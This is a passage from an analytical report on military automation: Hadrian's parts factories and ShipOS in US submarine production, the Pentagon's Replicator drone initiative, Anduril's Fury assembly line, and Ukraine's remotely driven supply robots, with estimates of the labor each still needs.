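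The Navy's figure measures how fast the software makes a schedule, not how good the schedule is. The Navy also doesn't say whether the ten minutes include a planner's time to check the result. The way the Navy pays for the software may produce better evidence. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that Palantir's payments will depend heavily on objective results, such as delivering a particular valve in 10 months instead of 12. The first contract lasts two years and aims to reach 100 suppliers. After that, suppliers are supposed to pay for the software themselves. By then they will have a good idea of what it is worth, and some will have little money to waste.

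A rule requiring a person at every welding station would not affect Ship OS, even though the software would help decide what each welder did next. A yard that kept all its production workers but let its planners go could lose the ability to run without the software. A sensible rule would require yards to keep enough planners who can build a schedule by hand, and to have them practice. Proposals for chemical plants describe a similar fallback. With about four planners per yard, it would be cheap.

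### Where the figures come from

The Navy and the companies supplied almost all of the performance figures for these programs, and each had a reason to make the programs look good. No one else appears to have published a test of any of them.

| Figure | Who gave it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million for Hadrian | Navy and Hadrian | None needed to show the commitment; results unaudited |
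| 80 percent of Factory 4's work automated | Hadrian's stated goal | None; the plant is not yet at full production |
| Training in about 30 days | Hadrian's stated goal | None |
| Schedule planning cut from 160 hours to under 10 minutes | Navy, from a trial | None published |
| Material reviews cut from weeks to under an hour | Navy, from a trial | None published |
| Up to $900 million for Path and GrayMatter | HII | None needed; it is a conditional maximum |
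| Surface work up to 12 times as fast | GrayMatter | None published |
| Throughput up 14 percent in 2025 | HII | None published |
| 13 to 18 million hours per Virginia-class submarine | Navy | None published; an older figure is lower |

GAO testified about submarine suppliers in April 2026, a month after Factory 4's ribbon-cutting and too early to judge what the factory makes.

### Labor hours in a submarine

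Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, whom the Navy put in charge of submarine production, said at a conference in March 2026 that a basic Virginia-class attack submarine takes about 13 million labor hours to build, one with extra payload space 18 million, and a Columbia-class missile submarine 34 million. He said that building two attack submarines and one missile submarine a year would take about 70 million hours, which is the total for two of the larger Virginias and a Columbia. That is enough labor for 5.4 basic Virginias, roughly matching the Pentagon's estimate that the yards must build the equivalent of five older Virginias a year.

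Suppose a Virginia submarine takes 15 million hours to build, and 20 percent of them, or 3 million, go into parts that factories like Hadrian's could make. The 20 percent is an assumption that no published figure supports. If the factories automated 80 percent of those hours, they would save 2.4 million and leave 12.6 million per submarine. The same workforce could then build 15/12.6, or about 1.19, times as many submarines. That would raise the recent rate of 1.1 attack submarines a year to about 1.3, still well short of two.

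The result depends heavily on the two shares:

| Assumed share of hours in parts | Extra output if machines take over half of them | Extra output if machines take over 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 19 percent |
| 30 percent | 18 percent | 32 percent |

The size of Factory 4 gives a rough check on these shares. Its planned 900 employees would work about 1.9 million hours a year. If each hour produced five times as much as in an ordinary plant, the factory would do work that now takes about 9.4 million hours, or 13 percent of Gaucher's 70 million. With two more factories to come, a 20 percent share seems possible.

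But the calculation assumes that freed workers move to other submarine work, and many would not. A machinist at a small Ohio supplier that loses a valve order to Alabama will not become a hull welder in Connecticut. If Gaucher's hours cover only the two submarine yards, they exclude parts from outside suppliers, and automating those parts saves the yards no hours directly. The gain is easiest to achieve when a factory takes over work that the yards now do themselves. The Navy says it wants factories to do this so that the yards can concentrate on building submarine modules.

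Automated parts factories could also help more than the formula suggests. Gaucher listed three ways to speed up production: more workers, higher productivity, and better delivery of parts just before the yards need them. A late torpedo tube can hold up a submarine even when there are plenty of welders. If late parts are the main limit on production, a factory that delivers them on time is valuable even if it saves no labor. Labor and parts probably both limit submarine production.

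Inexperience may be adding more hours than parts factories could remove. An encyclopedia article, *Virginia-class submarine*, gives the older figure of about nine million hours per submarine. It is a weak source, and the older and current counts may cover different work. If they are comparable, a basic Virginia now takes 4 million more hours than it used to, while automated parts would save 2.4 million in the illustration. Yards that kept their workers long enough to learn the job might recover some of those hours without robots.

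The Navy is also paying for more capacity outside the two yards. Austal's new module plant in Alabama will be able to do nearly 2 million hours of fabrication and outfitting a year, according to the U.S. Navy. A much larger project came later in 2026. Anduril, a weapons company best known for drones, will build a submarine yard at Sparrows Point in Maryland with $2.9 billion from the Navy and $3.7 billion in private capital. The Maritime Executive's *Anduril and US Navy Invest $6.6B for New Submarine Manufacturing Yard* reports the White House's claim that the yard would add about 9 million labor hours of capacity a year, an increase of 15 percent. That implies a base of about 60 million hours, so the yard would bring the total to about 69 million, close to the 70 million Gaucher needs.

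Anduril expects to create more than 3,100 jobs at the yard. At 2,080 hours each, 3,100 people would work about 6.4 million hours a year, about 2.6 million short of the promised 9 million. Overtime or later hiring may make up the difference. If Anduril plans to make it up with machines, they would do a little over a quarter of the work, far below Hadrian's 80 percent. The lower share would make sense, because Anduril plans to build large submarine blocks as well as parts, and blocks are much harder to automate. The company does not expect to start production there until 2030.

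## 2023 to 2025: the Replicator initiative

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose and quick to make in large numbers, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems would operate in several domains, including air and sea. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes Hicks saying the drones would help overcome the Chinese military's advantage of "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

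Replicator bought weapons and scouting craft, although it often comes up in discussions of military automation alongside cargo drones and robotic factories. Hicks once suggested that it could include ground robots for "novel logistics support". The Pentagon has not named a cargo carrier among its purchases, but it keeps part of the list secret. At a panel held days before the deadline, General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, said the military was "way behind" in using robots for logistics (Brookings transcript, *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025). Replicator also did not pay anyone to automate factories. It matters for the supply chain because manufacturers had to build thousands of drones quickly.

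### Existing designs and borrowed money

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' account of the initiative. Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and chose the name. The military services nominated designs they already had in development, the regional commands that would use them in combat described their needs, and Hicks chose among the designs. The Defense Innovation Unit ran the initiative day to day, but the services signed most of the contracts. Hicks feared that a central office that bought everything would leave the services' habits unchanged.

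Replicator saved time on approvals. Several offices normally have to confirm, one after another, that a weapon meets a real need, which can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials settled the question together on one secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. The Pentagon named a few of them in May 2024, and the first deliveries followed that month.

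Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. Because it began between budgets, the Pentagon first had to fund it by reprogramming, which means getting Congress's permission to move money approved for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service counts a $300 million reprogramming request for fiscal year 2023, $200 million in appropriations for 2024 and a $500 million request for 2025.

These add up to $1 billion, but the first two may overlap. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators took the money the Pentagon had offered to reprogram and put it into the 2024 budget instead. They also say the published figure of $200 million was deliberately lower than the real total, so that nobody could work out which drones the money was for. Congress then failed to pass a regular defense budget for 2025, and the reconciliation law of July 2025 provided $500 million for the same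 purpose.

The budget limited how many drones the Pentagon could buy. Aditi Kumar, the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command until early 2025, told the Brookings panel that American drones still cost about $150,000 to $200,000 each. At those prices, $1 billion buys about 5,000 to 6,700 drones, if none of it goes to boats or software. Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 drones a month. Most of those were far simpler, and some cost as little as $300, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*.

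### The drones and the software to run them

The Congressional Research Service and T.S. Allen, who directed the drone part of Replicator until mid-2025, name these systems:

| System | Maker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and then dives into it |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps |
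| Ghost-X | Anduril | Scouting for the Army |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Scouting for the Army |
| Dive-LD (reported, not confirmed) | Anduril | Underwater vehicle |
| Uncrewed boats | Not officially named | An uncrewed fleet for the Navy |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Not named | Cheaper long-range strike for the Air Force, still in development |

Hicks approved a second group in the summer of 2024 and announced it that November. This time the services had to pay for any new hardware themselves, and the central money went to software for communications, command, and cooperation between different kinds of drone. Kumar said she had started out thinking about how to field more machines, but software turned out to be the harder problem. Her colleagues spent six months just gathering the Pentagon's scattered test data in a few places where developers could use it.

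The number of people a drone force needs depends on this software. A force flying 5,000 drones needs 5,000 operators if each drone requires its own, but 167 if one operator can direct 30. Kumar put the hard technical threshold at about 30 machines working together, and said that the Pentagon had not yet worked through it. In the summer of 2025, a software fault caused two autonomous boats to collide in a test off California, and the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator.

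Hicks had intended from the start to repeat the process for other problems. In September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose defense against small drones as the focus of Replicator 2, to protect the most important bases and troop concentrations. His successor, Pete Hegseth, moved its money to a new counter-drone task force in August 2025, and the Pentagon announced the first purchase in January 2026. These defenses may matter a good deal to military supply, since depots and ports are obvious targets, but they do not produce or move supplies.

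### Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract

Allen, who had run Replicator, told the Brookings panel that by the time he left, the program had delivered "hundreds" of drones and had "thousands more on contract". Hicks and Sherman date his departure to June 2025. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on the panel, later wrote that only hundreds had reached the forces by the summer, and Responsible Statecraft took its figure from the Congressional Research Service. Both later figures therefore rest on Allen's one remark.

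The remark still makes it unlikely that Replicator met its deadline. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 and "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, manufacturers would have had to deliver more than 1,000 drones between June and the end of August, after delivering fewer than 1,000 in the previous 13 months. Hicks and Sherman say that the initiative was on track when they left office in January 2025. They say they do not know whether it met the deadline, and that it may have reached its goal since. They point out that high winds and wildfires in southern California disrupted AeroVironment's production early that year.

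According to Responsible Statecraft, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some Replicator systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. DroneXL (2025), citing the same report, adds that a BlackSea boat drifted off after its steering failed, that target-recognition software failed in drills, and that three of about a dozen systems were still in development when selected.

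Hicks had denied in 2024 that the Pentagon was buying weapons before their designs were finished. But Kumar told the panel that her team had knowingly bet on some new systems that might not work, because new firms need orders before they can build up factories. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge in a note to their history that some of the nominated systems needed further development. The insiders and the Journal largely agree that some of the chosen systems were unfinished, but disagree about whether choosing them was a mistake.

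The complaint about price and speed of manufacture is more damaging, because Replicator was meant to prove that the Pentagon could buy in quantity. Allen's own account partly supports the critics. He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones before Replicator and came to count them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

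Nobody outside the government can check how many drones arrived by August 2025, how many of them work, or what each cost, whereas auditors of the shell program published monthly output for each plant. Hicks and Sherman have an interest in their program's reputation and have seen only public information since January 2025. The Journal's reporters had sources with newer knowledge, but readers cannot tell how typical the reported failures were. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation in July 2024, which the Congressional Research Service still listed as ongoing in January 2026.

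### Building drones by hand

Replicator called for large numbers of drones, which raised the question of who would make them. Kumar recalled that production of the Switchblade 600 was still in single digits when the Pentagon decided to buy it in bulk. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) argued that the initiative could succeed only if the Defense Department invested in new government-owned factories as well as in drones. The department has disclosed no such investment in factories, and private firms built the new factories instead.

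Anduril is building the largest of these plants, Arsenal-1, near Columbus, Ohio. Fortune (2025) reported that the original plan was for 5 million square feet, 4,000 jobs and production from July 2026. Anduril sold at least two kinds of drone to Replicator, but Arsenal-1's first product is the Fury, an uncrewed Air Force combat jet that flies alongside piloted fighters and is not among the known Replicator systems. The plant is therefore evidence of how a leading American drone maker chooses to manufacture, but not of how AeroVironment or BlackSea do.

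Anduril chose to have people build its Fury drone. Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026) reports that they work by hand at 22 stations. They assemble the structure at the first four stations. They install hydraulics, fuel systems and electronics at the next seven, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of 'Fury' Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. They then fit the landing gear, which lets the aircraft roll between stations, and add the wings and engine. They test the aircraft at the last three stations.

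John Malone, who runs aircraft production, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he had deliberately kept robots off the line. He had worked at Tesla when it tried to automate everything for its Model 3 car. He said the attempt endangered the increase in production, and "we ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot". He expects the people who build the first Furys to learn which tasks are worth automating. This sequence is sounder than the one at Mesquite, where the Army paid for robots to feed presses that could not yet make a good shell.

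Production began in March 2026, about four months early according to DroneXL (2026), and the first Fury came off the line in late July. WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) reported that the main hangar was still incomplete and a second building was only a shell.

Anduril plans for each Fury to spend five days at each station when the plant runs one shift. Once every station is full, one aircraft leaves the line every five days, or about 50 in a year of 250 working days. Three shifts would make 150, the figure Axios gives for the plant at full strength. Malone also said that with three shifts, an aircraft would move to the next station after a day and six hours. That is 30 hours of work at each station instead of 40, so he must expect the work to speed up or be counting on something he did not explain.

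The labor needed can only be guessed. A launch team of about 30 people built the first aircraft. If they worked on nothing else, had no help and put in 40 hours a week for 18 weeks, it took about 21,600 hours, excluding the suppliers' work on parts. Building 150 a year at that rate would take about 1,560 workers. Practice should reduce that number, and robots could reduce it further, so Anduril may well automate once the design settles.

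For now, a law requiring human workers at Arsenal-1 would cost Anduril almost nothing, and its workers could stop production by going home. The company's promises to Ohio may do as much as such a law to keep people working there. IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* says that Anduril has committed $910.5 million and 4,008 jobs by 2035, although it expected to employ only 250 people at the end of 2026. But the promise covers only the total number of jobs, so Anduril could keep it by employing engineers and office staff while machines took over the assembly line.

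A strike at a drone factory could affect a war sooner than a strike at a shipyard, because armies use up attritable weapons. At the rate Ukraine was using drones, Replicator's entire $1 billion worth of drones would last two to three weeks. A war in the Pacific would probably use up bigger drones more slowly.

Many of the people who supply drone parts and materials work abroad, so an American staffing law would not cover them and robots in American factories would not replace them. Allen said that nearly all processing of most critical minerals, including those in drone batteries, takes place in China and Malaysia. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese firm DJI had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their components. Kumar thought that Replicator's orders were too small to test these supply chains, and that trying to make hundreds of thousands of drones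 would reveal the weak points.

### The proposal for a third Replicator

Drones also need people after they leave the factory. In *Replicator 3 Should Be the Sustainment Revolution* (War on the Rocks, November 2025), Nick Johnson, a Navy officer and former fighter pilot, proposed a Replicator 3 devoted to sustainment, the military's word for keeping equipment supplied and working. This was a personal proposal, and the Pentagon has not adopted it.

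Johnson argues that people wrongly expect uncrewed forces to need less support. Small quadcopters in Ukraine last only a few flights, but the Pacific needs larger craft that can cover long distances and may sit for years in salt air before use. Their batteries die, spark plugs foul and parts corrode, with no crew aboard to notice. Replacing one big ship with many small craft may reduce the work at major depots but adds routine maintenance near the front.

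He supports this with the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which by his figures employs nearly 1,700 engineers and technicians for about 1,500 cars. At the same ratio, 5,000 drones would need about 5,700 people. That is surely too many, because the taxis run every day while the drones spend most of their time in boxes, and because the Waymo figure includes engineers who develop the software. Still, the example supports his narrower point that automation moves labor from one job to another, as the K-MAX did in Afghanistan.

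Johnson wants the Pentagon to reserve a minimum share of each drone budget for maintenance, pay contractors for keeping equipment working, and help allies in the region run repair sites. Small teams would swap batteries, refuel craft and update software at remote bases. He accepts some automation and describes a future network that is partly autonomous. But because commanders need the drones to fly, his plan would create thousands of new posts, and the people in them could ground the drones by refusing to work. A law requiring human maintainers would make little difference until robots could do the repairs.

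Johnson had held a fellowship at Anduril, which might give him a reason to praise drones, but hardly to stress how much maintenance they need. His critics could fairly reply that the Pentagon should buy cheaper drones and replace them instead of repairing them, which would shift the work back to the factory.

### The handover to DAWG

By September 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator's drone work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. The Journal gave delays as one reason for the move. Hicks and Sherman note that the Defense Innovation Unit's two-year effort had reached its end anyway. DroneXL reported that the new group had two years to deliver working prototypes.

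That December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander in the Pacific, said the initiative was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with its drones in secure places. According to Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'*, DAWG would focus on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate program, Drone Dominance, bought small ones for front-line units. By May 2026, as Defense One described it, the Pentagon was funding DAWG like a permanent branch of the military, with a budget far larger than Replicator's.

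## 2022 to 2026: supply by ground robot in Ukraine

Uncrewed ground vehicles in Ukraine mainly carry supplies, a job done by none of the systems that Replicator is known to have bought. The typical vehicle is a battery-powered cart on tracks or wheels that takes ammunition, food and water to a position and sometimes brings a wounded soldier back. A soldier drives it from a shelter some kilometers away.

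### Why crewed vehicles stop short of the front

Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that by late 2023, Russian drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive near the front. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The volunteer group Dignitas Ukraine reports a brigade commander's estimate that his unit lost up to ten vehicles a week on supply runs before it had robots. Jamming the pilot's radio gave drivers some protection until Russia began flying FPV drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot interrupt. Kirichenko writes that in 2025 these drones extended the danger deep into the Ukrainian rear.

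Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the strip where drones can find and hit whatever moves. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* gives the length of supply routes through it as 15 to 20 kilometers, sometimes more. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes a zone dozens of kilometers deep on both sides of the front. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometers to reach or leave their positions. Oleksandr Pivnenko, the commander of Ukraine's National Guard, told LB.ua in *Командувач Нацгвардії Олександр Півненко* (2026) that his forces had recorded almost 2,000 Russian drones at one time in a single corps's sector, and that sending teams of soldiers to bring people out had become practically impossible.

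Large trucks still bring goods to distribution points in the rear. Soldiers used to move the loads from there to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally onto their own backs. Each transfer reduced the load and gave Russian scouts a pattern to notice. Robots took over the stretch from the last point a driver can reach at tolerable risk to the trench.

### One delivery

A delivery starts with a request from a forward position. The unit plans the mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and soldiers load a van with the cargo. CEPA, a Washington research institute, followed one such run. One soldier carried a shotgun to defend the team against drones, and once the robot was on the ground, another team member drove it by remote control while a third navigated. The robot reached the front in less than an hour, and soldiers came out of a dugout to collect the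 supplies. On the way back, the team spotted another of its robots broken down on the road. They sent out a rescue robot with a hook welded to it, and after several attempts the driver hooked the broken robot and towed it to the van.

Many runs are slow. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a night delivery over snow and ice at about eight kilometers an hour. At that speed, a route of 15 to 20 kilometers takes about two hours or more each way, and the operator needs an unbroken connection. Designers of many early robots assumed a range of two to five kilometers. Crews now switch among radio, Starlink satellite internet, fiber-optic cable and signal relays carried by aerial drones. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) calls Starlink the army's standard way to drive robots remotely, although the robots arrive without terminals and units have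 to fit their own. Since mid-2026 Russia has also been jamming the satellite frequencies that Starlink uses. If the video fails, the robot can be stranded in a crater or on an open road until somebody fetches it.

Robot operators have a limited view. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes an operator of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade, call sign Sid, who has only a front camera and can see the road but not the sky. According to Asia Times, Russian jamming often cuts off GPS, and crews then steer by what they recognize on the screen. An American bomb-disposal soldier, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recalled a similar problem in Afghanistan in 2013, when he spent nearly 40 minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras showed what lay under the tracks. During one Ukrainian evacuation, three wounded soldiers riding on a robot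 helped by watching the sky for drones and cleaning mud and ice off its camera.

None of these steps is autonomous. Soldiers load and unload by hand, and an operator drives. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, the government's defense technology agency, told UNITED24 Media that the operator makes the key decisions during a mission, although autonomy is developing quickly. After the mission, the Delta software generates a report and calculates the unit's reward, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026), though Brave1's staff still verify the delivery.

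RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why driving will be hard to automate. Driverless cars already have trouble following traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings, and a battlefield is at least as complex. Carrying the necessary computer on board would make a robot more expensive and complicated, while sending its data to a computer elsewhere would leave it dependent on the same vulnerable link.

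### Missions and tons

The Defense Ministry's monthly counts are the most complete figures. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) gives 2,931 missions for November 2025. *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (Ukrinform, 2026) gives 31,398 for October 2026, counting only supply and evacuation. The total for January to October 2026 is about 171,000.

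Until May, nearly all the growth during 2026 came from more units taking up robots:

| Month | Missions | Units using UGVs | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | 67 | 44 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

Missions more than doubled again between May and October. By then almost every brigade had a ground-robot company or battalion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), so each unit was probably running more missions. Better recording may explain part of the rise. Since autumn 2025, units have earned points for each verified delivery, which they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to log every run.

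The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) reports loads of 200 to 300 kilograms. If every October mission had carried that much cargo, the robots would have moved about 200 to 300 metric tons a day. The real total was lower because some missions collected the wounded and the dead. Even 300 tons would fill only about ten of the medium-security truck convoys that Marines planned for in Afghanistan, and that cargo had to supply a front roughly 1,200 kilometers long.

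Brigades publish their own figures, which nobody outside seems to check. The 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the best-equipped, told War on the Rocks that its robots carried 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Using Unmanned Ground Robots That Could Change Warfare* gives 370 tons for the brigade's best month. One battalion of the Azov Corps moves more than 40 tons a month. In London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets*, the Artan special operations unit, part of military intelligence, reported 41 tons and 45 rescued soldiers for the whole summer of 2026, but not how many robots it used.

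Claims about the robots' share of deliveries are harder to use because they cover different units and change with the season. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment reports up to 90 percent, and the 7th Corps reported about the same for parts of the Pokrovsk sector. A battalion commander put the share at about 80 percent for the whole Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Small Wars Journal applies the 80 percent figure to Ukrainian front-line logistics in general, which probably generalizes from a few strong units to the entire army. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, a commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade said that ground robots had handled up to 80 percent of logistics in summer but only about 50 percent after the weather worsened and machines ran short. Heavy aerial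 drones carry much of the rest, and they bring nearly everything to some of the most forward positions.

In April 2026 the defense minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, set a goal of moving all front-line logistics to robots.

### Orders, prices and losses

By August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted more than 22,000 UGVs, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). It had planned 25,000 for the first half of the year alone, and President Zelensky's goal for all of 2026 is 50,000. The comparison with 2025 implies that the ministry contracted somewhat more than 11,000 that year. A ministry official had promised 15,000 deliveries in 2025, yet the ministry later said it had beaten all its targets for the year. Either it had lowered the target or the figures cover different purchases.

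Contract figures also don't show how many robots were delivered. By mid-May 2026, units had ordered over 3,000 robots through one official marketplace and received just over 1,000. The only available total from a manufacturer is from Tencore, which builds the widely used Termit. The company told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*, that it had delivered more than 4,000 robots, but did not say over what period.

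TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* puts the average price of a ground robot at about $30,000. Small Wars Journal gives a range of $10,000 to $30,000, and the Kyiv Post gives a base price of about $22,000 for the 3rd Assault Brigade's machines, half of which came from donations. The lower prices may leave out the Starlink terminals, cameras and night vision that units add themselves.

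Published figures for how long supply robots last vary widely. Supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties, according to The Insider. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, describes one Termit robot that made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. TechRadar reports that Ukraine loses 10 to 15 percent of the robots it deploys and repairs many of them, but gives no period, so the rate could be per mission or per month.

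The Pokrovsk average cannot hold for the whole front. The 2025 and 2026 contracts total about 33,000 vehicles. Even if the army had received all of them and Russia had destroyed every one, 171,000 missions would average about five per vehicle. Counting donated vehicles would lower that average somewhat, but excluding the many contracted robots that were still running or had not arrived would raise it, probably by more.

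The cost of each delivery depends on how many trips a robot survives. A $30,000 vehicle that carries 250 kilograms twice before a drone hits it costs $60 per kilogram delivered. If it makes 18 trips, the cost falls below $7 per kilogram. Ukrainian officers compare this with the 15 million hryvnias, around $340,000, that the state pays to the family of each soldier killed, and an operator quoted by Frontliner uses the same figure to argue that robots save money. In November 2025, a medical battalion lost six robots trying to reach a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him out over a 64-kilometer route. At $30,000 each, the six lost robots would have cost about half of one death payment.

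### People per robot

In July 2025 Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, a commander in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said of the robots, "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk" (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*). He added that each robot needs a crew. The run that CEPA followed used at least three people at the launch point. An ordinary army truck has a crew of two and carries many times the load.

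Others say that the robots do save labor. UNITED24 Media quotes an estimate that moving 500 kilograms on foot takes up to ten soldiers, each carrying 40 to 50 kilograms. The two claims are compatible, because one compares the robot with a truck and the other with people walking. Suppose that all of October's missions, about 1,000 a day, carried 250 kilograms of cargo with a crew of three. Moving the same 250 tons a day would take roughly these numbers of people:

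| Method | Load per trip | People per trip | People needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck convoy, medium security | 29 tons | 18 | 155 |
| Ground robot | 250 kilograms | 3 | 3,000 |
| On foot | 45 kilograms | 1 | 5,600 |

The truck figure uses the Marines' planning numbers for Afghanistan and assumes that trucks can survive on the road, which they no longer can near the front. Without robots, Ukraine would need 5,600 people instead of 3,000. The saving would be larger if crews made several runs a night. But the table leaves out the people who keep the robots working, and there may be many of them.

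Ukraine's army advertises for repair technicians separately from operators. Asia Times reports that one unit needs about a week to adapt each robot it receives. If each of the 22,000 robots contracted took one mechanic a week, adapting them all would take about 420 person-years, before any repairs. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that nearly 200 models are in use and that parts for them are scarce. Batteries also take up crews' time. Sid's robot should cover 20 kilometers on a charge, but in mud and snow it can only make the trip one way, and his crew then waits six to eight hours. When a robot bogs down, soldiers may walk several kilometers under the drones to free it, on the route the robot was supposed to spare them.

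Robots have reduced the number of people exposed to danger, but by less than their mission counts suggest. The most quoted figure for the benefit, a cut in casualties of up to 30 percent, is poorly supported. Euromaidan Press reports that the General Staff credits robots with achieving this cut, but War on the Rocks traces the figure to a 2024 General Staff model's estimate of what systematic use could achieve in the units that robots supply.

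The Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with uncrewed systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026). The plan depends on armed robots as well as supply robots, and some of the replaced troops would presumably become operators and mechanics. A Brave1 official said in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* that using more robots requires more operators, technicians and planners.

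Ukrainian supply therefore still depends on people who could halt it, although they now work farther from the front. If the operators stopped work, the robots would stop at once, and some positions already go several days without food or water. But an army could replace the operators fairly quickly. Sid was 54 and had been a soldier for six months when he learned to drive a robot in a few days, near the front, from crews in neighboring units. Experienced operators are much scarcer, and Euromaidan Press found that a lack of instructors limits training.

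A law requiring a human driver would not restrict Ukraine today, since every robot in these accounts already has one. It would begin to do so once software could finish a trip after the link failed. Jamming gives both armies a reason to want such software even if they have plenty of operators, and a commander whose robots stop in the open whenever the signal drops would push hard for an exemption. Armies could more easily accept a rule that people must load the cargo, because loading happens at the safer end of the route and does not depend on a signal.

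### Russian robots

Russia began testing a new generation of ground robots in 2023, most of them modified Chinese machines. In 2024 it moved to a domestic model, the tracked Kuryer, which resembles the Termit. Investigators have since identified 32 Russian models and documented at least 20 in combat. A Kuryer chassis costs about $14,000, judging by The Insider's comparison of prices with Russian death payments.

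Communications problems held back Russian robot deliveries. Russian units had been driving robots through unregistered Starlink terminals, which stopped working in Ukraine in February 2026. Most went back to radio, which fails behind hills and under jamming. Some units string out relays or send small Mavic drones to escort the robots, and some operators have had to stay beside the machine, which defeats its purpose. The cutoff, imposed from outside the Russian army, made deliveries shorter-ranged and less reliable though no operator refused to work, because supply by remote control depends on whoever runs the network as well as on the drivers.

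Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone development center, admitted that Russian use of ground robots had declined while Ukraine's grew. He blamed the lost connection, bureaucracy, and commanders who feared losing expensive equipment. The Insider concludes that such commanders find it easier to risk a soldier than a robot. In practice, Russian robots are not yet expendable, even though they seem to cost less than many Ukrainian ones.

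Photographs and videos confirmed the loss of 71 Russian ground robots and 207 Ukrainian ones by 1 April 2026. Both counts are surely far too low, but the gap fits the view that Ukraine uses many more. Russian use may have recovered since. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) claims more than 500 hits in August, and *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the ministry claimed more than 4,000 for the year by late November. The Ukrainian General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. The ministry may count robots that Ukrainian drones damaged or hit twice, while the General Staff may count only those destroyed. Even the lower figure means Russia has sent thousands of robots to the front.

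Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, which include drone crews of all kinds, had about 101,000 people in April 2026 and planned to grow to 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainian intelligence. An analyst quoted by The Insider expects Russia to eventually match the number of Ukraine's robots but not their effectiveness, because Russia has no equivalent of Starlink.

### What Western armies have copied

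Western armies have so far mostly studied Ukraine's ground robots. NATO's joint analysis and training center in Bydgoszcz, Poland, has begun collecting lessons from their use. In June 2025 the U.S. Army's training command assessed an attack that Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade had carried out with robots alone. The command recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robots that can breach obstacles. These recommendations concern assault, but about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation. American trials of uncrewed supply that drew on Ukraine's experience came later.

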